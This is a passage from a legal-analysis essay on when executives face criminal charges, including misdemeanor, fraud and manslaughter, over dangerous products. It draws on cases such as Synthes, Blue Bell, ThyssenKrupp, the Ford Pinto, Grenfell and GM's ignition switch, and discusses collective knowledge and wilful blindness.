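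Executives at Synthes, a medical-device maker, pleaded guilty to the same misdemeanor and went to prison. Norian, a Synthes subsidiary, made a bone cement called Norian XR, whose FDA-cleared label warned against using it for a painful type of spinal fracture common in old people. In pilot studies, the cement made human blood clot in a test tube, and clots lodged in the lungs of a pig. The company still had surgeons try it on spinal fractures without the FDA's permission, and stopped marketing it only after a third patient died on the operating table in January 2004. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Executives of International Medical Device Maker Sentenced to Prison* (2011), the two companies did not recall the cement, which would have meant telling the FDA about the deaths, and then made false statements to FDA inspectors.

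Judge Legrome Davis rated the wrongfulness of the conduct "11 on a scale of 10" at the sentencing of Michael Huggins, the former president of Synthes's North American business, according to WHYY's *Execs head to jail for flouting corporate responsibility*. Huggins and Thomas Higgins, the head of the spine division, each got nine months, and John Walsh, who ran regulatory affairs, got five. Davis also fined each of them $100,000. Richard Bohner, the vice president of operations, later got eight months, according to *Former Synthes Exec Sentenced to Eight Months*. *Four Former Executives Barred from Federal Programs for Unauthorized Human Testing* (Gaffney, 2012) reported that all four were then barred from federal health programmes.

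*Former Synthes Executives Get Jail Time for Illegal Norian Bone Cement Promotion* notes that nobody proved the cement had killed the three patients, but the misdemeanor did not require such proof. These executives differed from Purdue's in that the judge found they had known about the trials and taken part in them.

### When the fraud charges fail

Blue Bell, a Texas ice-cream maker, learned in February 2015 that state officials had found listeria in two of its products. Its drivers took the remaining stock off shop shelves, but the company did not announce a recall until 13 March, after tests had linked its ice cream to patients at a Kansas hospital. Prosecutors charged Paul Kruse, its president, with seven felonies. They alleged that he had ordered the withdrawal without telling shops the reason and told staff to blame an unspecified machine problem if customers asked, according to the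 U.S. Department of Justice's *Blue Bell Creameries Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $19.35 Million*.

Kruse's trial in August 2022 ended without a verdict. His lawyer told Food Safety News that ten jurors had favoured acquittal (*Plea agreement brings closure to Blue Bell's last case*). The Texas Lawbook reported that prosecutors first said they would retry him, then accepted a plea to the misdemeanor. In March 2023 the judge fined Kruse $100,000 and dismissed the felony charges.

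Three people died after eating contaminated ice cream, but all three deaths came before Blue Bell learned of the listeria, so the concealment that prosecutors alleged could not have caused them. Kruse also recalled every Blue Bell product and closed the factories by the end of April, which may have made it harder to persuade jurors that he meant to cheat customers. In the peanut case, by contrast, jurors could compare certificates with laboratory results.

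Prosecutors were similarly disappointed in the case of Acclarent, which made a small device that surgeons placed in a patient's sinuses. The FDA had cleared it for use with salt water, but prosecutors said that the chief executive, William Facteau, and the head of sales, Patrick Fabian, had always meant it to deliver a steroid and had hidden this from the FDA and investors. In 2016 a Boston jury acquitted both men of every fraud charge but convicted them of ten misdemeanors for shipping adulterated and misbranded devices. Neither went to prison, but Facteau was fined $1 million, the maximum for ten such counts. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2023. Because the misdemeanor requires no guilty mind, it is unclear from the verdict whether the jurors thought the two men knew they were breaking the law.

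### Why some executives got years and others probation

Sentences did not closely follow the number of victims. By official estimates, Quality Egg's eggs made more than twice as many people ill as Parnell's peanuts, yet the DeCosters got three months. Johannes Vulto got probation and a $100,000 fine, although his raw-milk cheese had caused an outbreak that killed two people and put eight others in hospital, according to Marler's *Jail Time*. The harm made a large difference only in cases like Parnell's, where a fraud conviction had already raised the maximum sentence far above a year.

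Among executives convicted only of the misdemeanor, whether they knew of the wrongdoing largely explains who went to prison. Judge Jones spared the Purdue executives prison because the government had not proved that they knew, while Judge Davis imprisoned the Synthes executives after finding that they did. The DeCosters were an intermediate case, because they had ignored warnings but did not know of the contamination. Each Synthes executive pleaded guilty to a single count, so none could have been sentenced to more than a year.

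The long prison sentences all followed fraud convictions. False records make fraud much easier to prove, because a person who invents a clean test result usually knows that no such result exists and wants someone else to rely on it. A jury can conclude this without deciding how much risk a food company may reasonably take. Parnell's certificates gave prosecutors this kind of evidence. The case against Kruse rested mainly on an alleged cover story and a delay, and most jurors were not convinced.

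Proof of deception does not guarantee prison, as the Magellan Diagnostics case shows. Magellan's LeadCare devices measured lead in blood, and one model accounted for more than half of all such tests in the United States from 2013 to 2017. The devices could give falsely low results on blood drawn from a vein, so children with lead poisoning might go untreated. In 2023 prosecutors charged the chief executive, Amy Winslow, the chief operating officer, Hossein Maleknia, and the head of quality and regulatory affairs, Reba Daoust, with wire fraud, conspiracy and misbranding. Prosecutors initially put the number of wrong results in the tens of thousands, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Amy Winslow, Hossein Maleknia and Reba Daoust*.

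All three pleaded guilty in March 2025, shortly before trial, to far less than the original charges. Winslow admitted one felony count of shipping misbranded devices with intent to mislead. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the count concerned a letter to customers that she edited in 2014, after the company discovered the malfunction. Maleknia admitted two such counts, and Daoust admitted making false statements.

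That autumn Judge Patti Saris sentenced Winslow to a year of home detention and a $10,000 fine, and Maleknia to nine months of home detention and a $20,000 fine. Daoust got a year's probation, half of it in home detention, and a $600 fine. Leah Foley, the chief federal prosecutor in Boston, said in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Former Executives for Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced for False Statements* that "regardless of the sentences imposed" the three had jeopardised the wellbeing of thousands.

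The plea agreements probably explain part of the difference in sentences between the Magellan and peanut cases. Wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison per count, while the misbranding felony carries up to three. Parnell went to trial and was convicted on 67 counts, whereas Winslow pleaded guilty to one. Nobody linked a death to Magellan's devices, either. But the agreements still allowed prison, and Judge Saris chose not to impose it. Sentences for executives who knowingly mislead customers about a dangerous product can therefore range from no prison time to many years.

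### The cases that prosecutors never brought

These comparisons cover only people whom prosecutors decided to charge, and the charges depended on the evidence of what those people knew. Prosecutors charge fraud when they have a forged certificate, but only the misdemeanor or nothing when their only evidence is an executive's job title. Some of the link between false records and long sentences may therefore come from how prosecutors select cases.

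The Purdue case also shows that the final charge can be a poor guide to what prosecutors believed. According to *Origins of an Epidemic* (Meier, 2018), a New York Times article based on the prosecutors' confidential report, they had investigated for four years and recommended felony charges against all three executives, including conspiracy to defraud the United States. They believed that the company had known of significant abuse soon after OxyContin went on sale in 1996 and had concealed it. Sales staff had used the words "street value", "crush" or "snort" in 117 notes of visits to doctors and other medical staff between 1997 and 1999. In 2000 the marketing chief emailed Friedman about abuse of an earlier Purdue painkiller, and Friedman forwarded the message to Udell, asking, "You want all this chat on email?"

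Senior officials at the Justice Department did not support the felony charges, and the government settled. No court tested the prosecutors' evidence, and the executives' lawyers maintained that their clients had not known of significant abuse before 2000. John Brownlee, the chief federal prosecutor in the district, later testified that the misdemeanor charges were appropriate. The case produced the best-known modern conviction of executives without proof of knowledge, although the investigating prosecutors thought they could prove that the executives knew. Jones had to decide the prison question, which he called close, on the agreed facts.

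The public learned this only because the report leaked. Time reported that when senators pressed Brownlee about his evidence, he declined to describe it, citing the secrecy of grand juries, the panels that decide whether to approve felony charges. Thirteen years after the pleas, two senators were still asking for the report's release, according to the Office of Senator Sheldon Whitehouse's *Senators Hassan, Whitehouse Continue to Press for 2006 Purdue Pharma Prosecution Memo* (2020). When prosecutors drop a case entirely, there is usually no plea or judgment to show what they found.

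Even a successful prosecution may not reach the top of a company. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Three former Synthes officials sentenced to prison* (2011), Bohner's lawyer told the judge at the Synthes sentencing that the chairman of the board, whom prosecutors had not charged, was the ultimate authority and responsible for the trials. The lawyer then collapsed, and the court postponed Bohner's sentencing. No court decided whether the lawyer's claim about the chairman was true, and a defence lawyer has a motive to blame someone higher up.

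Executives at other companies never faced criminal charges. Sepinwall cites Johnson & Johnson, which recalled more than 50 products, including Tylenol and Benadryl, between the start of 2010 and April 2011. The FDA said in 2010 that it would consider misdemeanor prosecutions of responsible executives, but by 2014 prosecutors had charged none. A recall does not prove a crime, and some of these recalls may have been careful responses to small faults. Court files cover only the few cases in which prosecutors filed charges. To estimate how likely an executive is to face charges after a product hurts people, a researcher would need a list of all such products and some record of what each company's managers knew.

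## When does releasing a risky product become manslaughter?

Barry Cadden and Glenn Chin were convicted of manslaughter over the mouldy steroid injections, but few other executives have faced a homicide charge over a product. In a manslaughter case, unlike a fraud case, the court must decide how dangerous a product a company may lawfully sell. Makers of ladders, kitchen knives and cars know that their products will sometimes kill people, so the law needs a way to tell an acceptable risk from a criminal one.

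Under the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, a person who kills recklessly commits manslaughter, and a person who kills through criminal negligence commits the lesser crime of negligent homicide. English law has an offence called gross negligence manslaughter. Many civil-law countries go further and can treat a death as intentional if the accused foresaw and accepted it.

### What makes a risk reckless

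Under the Code, an executive is reckless only if they "consciously" disregarded the risk. A test report that never left the engineering department is therefore not enough, however foolish the executive was not to ask. But the executive only needs to have been aware of the danger. If they knew that heaters were catching fire, believing the risk was worth taking is not an automatic defence, because the jury decides whether it was.

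The risk must also be substantial. The Code sets no figure, and with mass-produced goods it is unclear whether to measure the risk to each owner or the total risk from all sales. Suppose a heater has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing its owner, and the company has sold three million. Each owner is in little danger, but the company can expect three deaths a year. The Code's definition refers to a risk that death "will result from his conduct", and the conduct here is selling three million heaters, so a prosecutor has a good argument for using the total. On that reading, almost any popular product carries a substantial risk of death, and the outcome depends on whether the company had a good enough reason to take that risk.

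Recklessness requires that the risk be unjustifiable. Hawaii's criminal code follows the Model Penal Code here, and the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes an example from the Code's chief drafter. A surgeon who performs an operation that he knows will very probably kill the patient is not reckless if he reasonably believes that the patient has no safer chance. The surgeon has a proper purpose and no better option. For products, the lack of a better option matters more, because nearly every product has some proper purpose. An executive who could have removed the danger and kept the benefits is in a much weaker position than the surgeon.

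Finally, ignoring the risk must be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would have behaved in the same situation. The jury considers how great the risk was, what the accused was trying to achieve and what he or she knew. The drafter conceded that any formula for the final judgment would "beg the question", since jurors must decide whether the conduct deserves condemnation. An executive therefore cannot be certain, on the day of release, whether a jury would consider the decision a gross deviation. The jurors will also know that somebody died, which the executive did not know when making the decision.

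### Criminal negligence and the English offence

Criminal negligence differs from recklessness only in that the accused failed to notice the danger. Some scholars think only civil courts should deal with such people. The Code's drafters answered that the prospect of conviction gives people a reason to think before they act, though they agreed that negligence should not be enough for most crimes. According to the Hawaii State Legislature, jurors may consider a physical condition such as blindness, but not low intelligence or a careless temperament.

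In English law, a person can also be guilty of manslaughter without noticing the danger. John Adomako was an anaesthetist who failed for several minutes to notice that his patient's breathing tube had come loose during an eye operation, and the patient died. In *R v Adomako* (1994), the House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld his conviction. The prosecution had to prove that he owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the death, and that his conduct was bad enough in all the circumstances for the jury to consider it criminal.

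The House of Lords took the duty of care from the ordinary civil law of negligence. Buell rejects this step for American law. An English prosecutor can start from a civil duty, but must still show that the executive personally owed it, not only the company.

Two junior doctors later attacked the English test as circular. Amit Misra and Rajeev Srivastava had missed a severe infection in a man recovering from knee surgery, and he died of it. They argued that telling a jury to convict if the conduct was criminal gave it no rule to apply. In *R v Misra* (2004), the Court of Appeal replied that jurors decide whether the negligence was gross, not what the law is, and if it was gross, the law makes it a crime. This is not much more precise than the American formula. The court did limit the offence by settling that the accused's conduct must have created an obvious risk of death, not just of serious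 injury.

In *R v Rose* (2017), the Court of Appeal quashed an optometrist's manslaughter conviction. Honey Rose had given a seven-year-old boy a routine eye test without properly examining the backs of his eyes, where swelling would have revealed the fluid on his brain that killed him five months later. The court held that a reasonable person must have been able to foresee a serious and obvious risk of death based on what the accused knew at the time, not on what a proper examination would have revealed.

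*Rose* could protect an executive who cancels safety tests and so never learns that heaters catch fire. If nothing already known pointed to an obvious risk of death, the prosecution cannot rely on what the tests would have shown. An American jury applying the Code might convict the same executive of negligent homicide if it found that a reasonable heater maker would have recognised the danger of selling untested heaters. The defence would reply that the Code also judges defendants by the circumstances known to them.

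English juries have convicted sellers of manslaughter. Mohammed Zaman, who owned several restaurants in Yorkshire, replaced almond powder with a cheaper nut mixture that contained peanuts. He carried on after a customer had an allergic reaction, and in 2014 another customer, who had asked for a nut-free meal, died. Zaman was sentenced to six years in prison. He ran a small business and chose the ingredient himself, so prosecutors did not face the problem of delegation, which shields managers of large firms.

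### Accepting a death: the ThyssenKrupp fire

Italian prosecutors tried to convict the head of a large company of intentional homicide after a fire killed seven workers at ThyssenKrupp's plant in Turin. On the night of 5 December 2007, a strip of steel rubbed against the frame of a production line, and the sparks set fire to oily paper on the floor. The flames burst a hose of high-pressure hydraulic oil. The oil exploded into a burning cloud 12 metres wide, killing the workers, who had come close with hand-held extinguishers.

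The company was closing its Turin plant and moving the equipment to Terni. Harald Espenhahn, the chief executive of the Italian subsidiary, had postponed spending on fire safety at the plant, first to the next financial year and then until after the move. According to *Cassazione Penale, Sezioni Unite, 18 settembre 2014 n. 38343* (2014), a judgment of Italy's highest criminal court, he had reason to know the risk of fire. Fire had destroyed another of the group's plants in 2006, and the group then made fire prevention an absolute priority and set aside several million euros extra for Espenhahn's company. Advisers to the insurer had recommended an automatic system to detect and put out fires. After the deaths, inspectors found 116 irregularities at the plant.

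Prosecutors relied on conditional intent, which Italian lawyers call *dolo eventuale*. In 2011 a Turin court agreed that Espenhahn had foreseen deadly accidents and accepted the risk. It sentenced him to 16 years and 6 months for intentional homicide and other offences (Aimi, 2017, *Si conclude definitivamente il processo ThyssenKrupp*). Five other managers received sentences ranging from 10 years and 10 months to 13 years and 6 months for negligent homicide and for deliberately omitting safety equipment.

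An appeals court changed Espenhahn's crime to negligent homicide, aggravated because he had foreseen the danger, and cut his sentence to ten years. The judges reasoned that he wanted to save money, but a major fire would wreck equipment the company meant to reuse, stop production and lead to large compensation claims. They thought it inconceivable that an experienced businessman would accept those losses for the sake of the savings. They found it more likely that he had trusted the workers to put out any fire, as they did almost every day. They called this trust enormously imprudent, and therefore negligent.

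The prosecutor objected that Espenhahn had no rational basis for that trust. The most skilled workers had already left, the extinguishers were inadequate, and the emergency plan sent the remaining workers towards the flames. He also disputed the appeals court's view that conditional intent requires proof that the accused would have gone ahead even if certain of the result. He argued that this question is hypothetical and that almost no employer would meet the test, since almost none would accept workers' deaths to save money on equipment.

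In 2014 the Corte di Cassazione agreed with the appeals court that this was negligence. It drew on an earlier case about a driver who ran a red light and killed two people on a motorcycle. The judges in that case had held that a driver is guilty of intentional homicide only if he accepted the death itself, not just a dangerous situation. Otherwise, every driver who runs a red light in traffic and kills someone would be guilty of it. The court contrasted this with a man who fled the police in a stolen two-tonne van, running one red light after another at about 100 kilometres an hour until he hit a car. He could be guilty of intentional homicide if he had weighed other people's lives against his escape and accepted that they might die.

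The court also set aside part of the case on causation. Even if the company had moved quickly, the automatic system could not have been ready before mid-2009, so its absence did not cause the fire. The other failings still supported the homicide convictions. At resentencing, the six men received between six years eight months and nine years eight months, and the Corte di Cassazione (2016) dismissed their final appeals. Aimi criticises the new sentences because the judges did not reduce the penalty for homicide even though one of the main accusations no longer stood.

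A disaster usually costs a company far more than prevention would have, and this reasoning protects most executives from a charge of intentional homicide. It would not protect an executive who had calculated that compensating the victims was cheaper than fixing the fault, and it did not save Espenhahn from a long sentence for negligence.

### Deaths that a maker can predict

A car maker's position looks worse than Espenhahn's in one respect, because he may have believed that nobody would die, while a company that sells a million cars knows that some of the people in them will. Under the Code, a person who is aware that death is "practically certain" to result from their conduct kills knowingly, which is murder. Italian law has a similar category for results that the accused foresees as certain or highly probable. The Corte di Cassazione illustrates it with a man who burns down his house for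 the insurance money, knowing that a paralysed old woman will die inside.

No prosecutor treats ordinary car makers as murderers, though they know that somebody will die in their cars. The reason is hard to explain, but it may be that cars are useful, that drivers accept some risk in return, and that governments license the trade on those terms. This is a better explanation than that car makers, unlike an arsonist, don't know who will die. A person who poisons one bottle in a supermarket doesn't know the victim either, but is plainly a murderer and offers the public nothing in return for the risk.

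This explanation does not fit the Code well, because the Code mentions justification in its definition of recklessness but not in its definition of knowledge. A court would have to rely on a separate defence, such as the one for choosing the lesser evil. In practice prosecutors would charge recklessness, and the jury would need to know what else the company could have done, because the predicted number of deaths would not be enough to decide the case.

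### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a car maker sells a feature that steers and brakes while the driver supervises. Customers drive 2.4 billion kilometres a year with it switched on. The company estimates that the feature prevents 12 deaths a year and causes 6 that would not otherwise have happened. Engineers find a fault behind most of those 6 deaths and need three months to fix it. They also find that the fault is dangerous mainly in the dark, so the company could switch the feature off at night.

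| Choice | Period | Deaths caused | Deaths prevented | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without limits | One year | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Release, but off at night | One year | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Release without limits | Three months | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Delay until fixed | Three months | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the only alternative is a three-month delay, the executive can justify the release. The delay would avoid 1.5 deaths but allow 3 that the feature would have prevented. Like the surgeon, the executive takes a serious risk because the other option is worse.

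The night restriction changes the answer because the feature saves only 2 of its 12 lives a year at night but causes 5 of its 6 deaths then. Switching it off at night raises the net number of lives saved from 6 a year to 9. The executive cannot excuse the night-time deaths by pointing to lives saved in daylight, because the company could save those lives without running the feature at night. The best course is to release the feature at once, switch it off at night and restore night-time use when the fix is ready.

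Choosing the worse option is not enough to make an executive guilty of manslaughter. An executive who saw only the yearly totals may not have known that night driving was the problem. Early data would not have revealed it either, because the company would expect only one or two night-time deaths in the first three months, too few to distinguish a fault from chance. The case for manslaughter is much stronger if engineers explained the fault and proposed the restriction, and the executive refused because it would hurt sales.

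Jurors may also weigh things that the totals leave out. The dead may include pedestrians, who never agreed to the risk, while the drivers chose the car and may have read a warning. The people killed can be identified, but the number of deaths prevented is an estimate, probably the company's own, and prosecutors would question how it was made. A jury may also ask how much the restriction would have cost and whether the company had told regulators about the fault. The Code does not make a net saving of lives a complete defence, nor does it make every avoidable death a crime.

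Under the Italian approach, an executive who read these figures and kept the feature on at night for the sake of sales would be closer to conditional intent than Espenhahn was. Espenhahn could hope that someone would put out a fire in time, but this executive could not hope that the deaths would be avoided, because the estimate already counted them.

The example also partly answers Buell's doubt that a criminal court could say when Clara's order for a small, cheap car became a crime. A court can ask whether someone offered the executive a specific, affordable improvement, and why he or she turned it down. It does not have to set a minimum price for cars.

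### The Ford Pinto trial

An Indiana jury faced a similar question in 1980. Clara's car closely resembles the Ford Pinto, which Ford designed in the late 1960s to weigh under 2,000 pounds and cost under $2,000. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could crush it. On 10 August 1978, a van hit a 1973 Pinto on a highway near Goshen, Indiana. The car caught fire, killing the teenage sisters Judy and Lyn Ulrich and their cousin Donna.

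A grand jury charged Ford Motor Company with three counts of reckless homicide. Indiana defined recklessness much as the Model Penal Code does, as a conscious and unjustifiable disregard of harm that substantially departs from acceptable conduct. Ford faced a maximum fine of $30,000, but a conviction would also have branded it a killer and helped people who were suing it.

The state's reckless homicide law was too new to cover the design of a 1973 car. Prosecutors therefore had to show that Ford was reckless in failing to repair the cars or warn their owners in the 41 days before the crash. Ford had announced a recall in June 1978, but the Ulrich family had not yet received a notice.

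In 1977 *Mother Jones* magazine published an internal Ford analysis of a proposed federal rule on fuel leaks, and many Americans came to believe that Ford had put a dollar value on its customers' lives. Ford's analysts estimated that an $11 safety improvement to each vehicle would cost $137 million in total. They valued the benefits at $49.5 million, from preventing 180 deaths (at $200,000 each), 180 serious burns and 2,100 vehicle fires.

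The memo is weaker evidence against Ford than its reputation suggests. Ford wrote it for the federal safety regulator in 1973, after the Pinto was already on sale. It dealt with rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and covered vehicles from every American manufacturer. The regulator supplied the $200,000 figure. The memo does not show that Ford decided to let Pinto owners burn to save $11 a car. Comparing costs with lives is not reckless in itself, because nobody can judge whether a risk is justified without doing so. But a company that assigns a price to each death has shown that it foresaw deaths, and jurors may find the calculation repellent.

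At trial, Judge Harold Staffeldt largely confined the evidence to the 1973 model. He kept out most of the internal documents that the prosecutor, Michael Cosentino, wanted to show the jury, including crash tests of earlier Pintos. This made it harder to prove what Ford had known about the tank. Ford's lawyers argued that the 1973 Pinto met the federal standards of its day and was comparable to other small cars. They also argued that the van had hit a stationary car at about 50 miles an hour, which would have ruptured the tank of any small car, and that Ford had carried out the recall as fast as it could.

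The jury acquitted Ford in March 1980 after four days of deliberation. The verdict does not settle whether the design was reckless, because the jurors had to judge only Ford's conduct over 41 days in 1978 and saw only part of the evidence. In a civil case in 1978, a California jury ordered Ford to pay $125 million in punitive damages over another Pinto fire, but the judge cut this to $3.5 million.

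Prosecutors charged no executive, and such a case would have been harder to bring than the one against the company. The people who approved the tank did so years before the Indiana law existed. To convict an individual, Cosentino would have had to find someone who knew of the danger in the summer of 1978, had the power and duty to warn owners sooner, and consciously chose not to. Ford's senior managers also worked in Michigan, where a county prosecutor with a small budget could not easily pursue them.

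### The Grenfell Tower investigation

British prosecutors are now considering manslaughter charges over a much larger fire. On 14 June 2017 flames spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. In its final report in 2024, the public inquiry accused the makers of the cladding panels and insulation of systematic dishonesty about how their products behaved in fires.

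Police finished handing prosecutors their evidence on the Grenfell fire in September 2026. The files cover 54 people and 20 companies and organisations, according to Hits Radio's *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people*. The organisations include the housing ministry and the local council, according to Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026). Police have asked prosecutors to consider corporate manslaughter, gross negligence manslaughter, health and safety offences, fraud and misconduct in public office. The Crown Prosecution Service has promised to decide before the fire's tenth anniversary in June 2027, according to The Star's *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire* (2026).

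Only an organisation can commit corporate manslaughter, so any homicide charge against a manager at a product maker would be for gross negligence manslaughter. A manager who had seen a panel burn fiercely in a test, and knew that builders were putting it on tall blocks of flats, could have foreseen an obvious risk of death. Under *Rose*, a manager who had never seen the test results could argue that the danger was not obvious from what he or she knew. Fraud charges would depend on what the managers told customers and certifiers, and would not require proof that their statements had caused a death.

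The Metropolitan Police's *Met investigation into Grenfell Tower fire on track to submit all charging*, an update published before the last files were ready, reports that detectives had taken 14,400 statements and stored more than 27,000 exhibits. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial* still expect the cases to be difficult because of the many potential defendants and the complex chains of responsibility. A panel maker can blame the architect who chose its product, the architect can blame the certificate, and the certifier can blame the information the panel maker supplied.

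## How is knowledge proved when many people each know a part?

In a large company, the facts that together reveal a danger often reach different people. Engineers see the test results, support staff hear the complaints, and the finance department knows what a repair would cost. An executive learns of the danger only if somebody combines these facts and reports them to the executive.

Employees also tend to soften bad news as they pass it up to executives. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* notes that employees may filter out negative information even when managers ask for it, and that senior managers may take the silence for agreement. A laboratory report of burning heaters might become "thermal issues" in a department summary and "on track" on the slide the chief executive sees.

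### The General Motors ignition switch

General Motors (GM) took about a decade to recall cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position during driving. This stalled the engine and disabled the power steering and airbags. Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to find out why the recall took so long, told a Senate committee that a single engineer had approved a switch far below GM's own specification (Valukas, 2014, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*). Colleagues who investigated the cars did not learn this until 2013.

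In 2004 and 2005, GM engineers knew about the stalls but did not realise that stalling disabled the airbags. They considered the fault a matter of "customer satisfaction" because they wrongly believed that drivers could still steer, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). Committees therefore debated whether a repair was worth the cost. In 2006 the engineer strengthened the switch but kept the old part number, so investigators could not understand why newer cars had such different accident records. By 2011, staff suspected the switch, and outside lawyers had warned GM that it might have to pay punitive damages. Even so, GM's most senior product-safety lawyer did not tell the company's general counsel about the many deaths and serious injuries, according to JD Supra's *The GM Safety Debacle*.

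In 2015 GM agreed to pay $900 million to end a criminal case over the switches, which investigators had by then linked to 124 deaths. Prosecutors did not charge any employees. Preet Bharara, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, explained that a given person "may have had only partial knowledge", according to Claims Journal's *Problem of Corporate Siloing an Obstacle in Charging GM Employees* (2015). He added that car makers can legally sell a potentially deadly product. Hiding a defect from regulators is a crime, but he thought car makers spread the duty to report so widely that no single person could be held responsible.

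Partial knowledge among employees explains GM's early conduct better than its conduct during the period covered by the charges. According to the Justice Department's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, the company concealed the defect from spring 2012 to February 2014, and its staff already suspected the ignition switch by the start of that period. To convict an individual for those years, prosecutors would have needed to show that the person had a duty to report the defect and meant to hide it.

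### Adding up what employees know

A company may be guilty of a crime that requires knowledge even if no single employee knew all the relevant facts. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston. Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and wilfully failing to do so was a crime. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, handed a teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, after a grand jury had demanded its records.

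The trial judge told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew through their work. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, "the bank knows them all". Lawyers call this the collective knowledge rule. The bank objected that the rule would turn poor internal communication, which is only negligence, into a crime that requires knowledge. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that large companies divide their work into compartments and cannot plead innocence just because nobody put the parts together.

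Knowledge alone was not enough to convict the bank, because the crime had to be wilful. The judge allowed the jury to find wilfulness if either an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties.

Lawyers still disagree about how much the conviction depended on combining employees' knowledge. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, argue that the appeals court relied on what one head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew. A former colleague testified that Murphy knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable but once chose not to file because he was "a good customer". The court relied on this testimony, but it also held that the jury could have found flagrant indifference in the staff's failure to ask whether the withdrawals were reportable. The jury had acquitted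 Murphy and another head teller of helping the bank break the law, so it may well have based the bank's conviction on flagrant indifference.

Scholars also disagree about how many courts follow the rule. Elliott, in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, writes that most federal appeals courts have adopted it, while Diamantis, in *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge*, counts only a few. Elliott agrees that courts seldom apply it. Courts are much less willing to add up employees' intentions than their knowledge. When PG&E stood trial in 2016 over the safety of its gas pipelines, the judge told jurors that the company had acted wilfully only if a particular employee had.

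The Justice Department has also become less keen on the rule. Matthew Galeotti, then head of its criminal division, said in *Head of Justice Department's Criminal Division Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks* (2025) that under the department's foreign bribery guidelines, prosecutors are to focus on what individuals did "rather than collective knowledge theories". By December 2025, according to Nyquist and colleagues, Galeotti and the deputy attorney general were saying that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only if they could also charge an individual.

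Even where courts accept the rule, it pools knowledge only for the company, so prosecutors cannot use it to convict an individual. If it applied to individuals, a chief executive would be treated as knowing every test result in every laboratory the company owned. Nyquist and colleagues imagine an employee who certifies to a government agency that a contract involves no conflict of interest, while a colleague who has never seen the certificate knows of one. When their knowledge is combined, the company made a false statement and had the facts to know it was false. But neither employee knowingly made a false statement, because the first believed it was true and the second did not make it.

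### Wilful blindness

An executive who avoids learning the truth may still count as knowing it. This is called wilful blindness, and the U.S. Supreme Court (2011) set out the modern test for it in *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a civil case about a deep fryer. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had copied a fryer that SEB had patented in the US and sold the copies to an American company. SEB sued and had to prove that Pentalpha knew the American sales infringed a patent.

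Pentalpha's chief executive, John Sham, held US patents and knew that goods made for other countries seldom carry US patent markings, but his company copied a fryer made for an overseas market. When the company then asked a lawyer whether it was free to sell its product, Sham did not tell him or her that it was a copy. The justices could think of no reason for this except to create "plausible deniability".

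The Court held that a person is wilfully blind if he or she

1. believes there is a high probability that a fact exists, and
2. takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

Although this was a patent case, the Court took the doctrine from criminal law, where nearly every federal appeals court already used it.

The Model Penal Code treats a person as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it does not. Unlike *Global-Tech*, the Code does not require that the person took steps to avoid learning the truth. An executive who strongly suspects a wiring fault but never asks about it may therefore "know" of it under the Code but not under *Global-Tech*.

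The Code expressly protects someone who sees strong signs of a fault but sincerely concludes that there is none. Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting in *Global-Tech*, argued that such a person could be held liable under the majority's test. He also argued that wilful blindness is not knowledge, and that judges should not widen a crime because the two seem equally blameworthy.

Recklessness requires less than either rule. A reckless executive is aware of a substantial risk that the wiring is faulty, whereas a careless one has not noticed the risk. The risk may be well short of a high probability, and the reckless executive need not have avoided finding out more. In *Global-Tech*, the Court rejected a lower court's test of "deliberate indifference to a known risk" because it was too close to recklessness.

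Prosecutors seldom need to prove wilful blindness in a manslaughter case, because recklessness is enough and easier to prove. Wilful blindness matters more for offences that require knowledge, such as knowingly selling a product that breaks a safety rule. It concerns existing facts, such as a faulty wire, and would not prove that an executive knew someone would die, because the Code requires awareness that a death is practically certain.

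### Three executives

Three hypothetical heater companies each sell a heater with a connector that sometimes overheats. At each company, engineers find the fault, sales continue, and a customer later dies in a fire.

Ruth, who runs the first company, reads the engineers' warning and keeps selling the heater. A court could convict her of manslaughter if it found that she was reckless and that a heater sold after she read the warning caused the death. She could also be guilty of an offence that requires knowledge of the fault, or of fraud if she told customers that the heater was safe. Similarly, Buell thinks Clara, the head of the car company, would probably have been reckless if her team had told her that only a possibly unsafe fuel tank would meet her limits and she had told them to build the car anyway.

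Martin, at the second company, has told his staff not to send him such warnings. His guilt depends on what he suspected when he gave the order. Suppose a supplier had just told him that the connectors were almost certainly burning. In that case, he believed that a fault was highly probable and took a deliberate step to avoid confirming it, so he could face much the same charges as Ruth.

But suppose Martin suspected nothing and gave the order in his first week because he dislikes long reports. Then he was neither wilfully blind nor reckless. A prosecutor could still argue that he was criminally negligent because no reasonable heater maker would refuse to hear about fires. In England, *Rose* might protect him. Jurors might not believe his explanation, though, because people rarely forbid reports they don't expect to receive.

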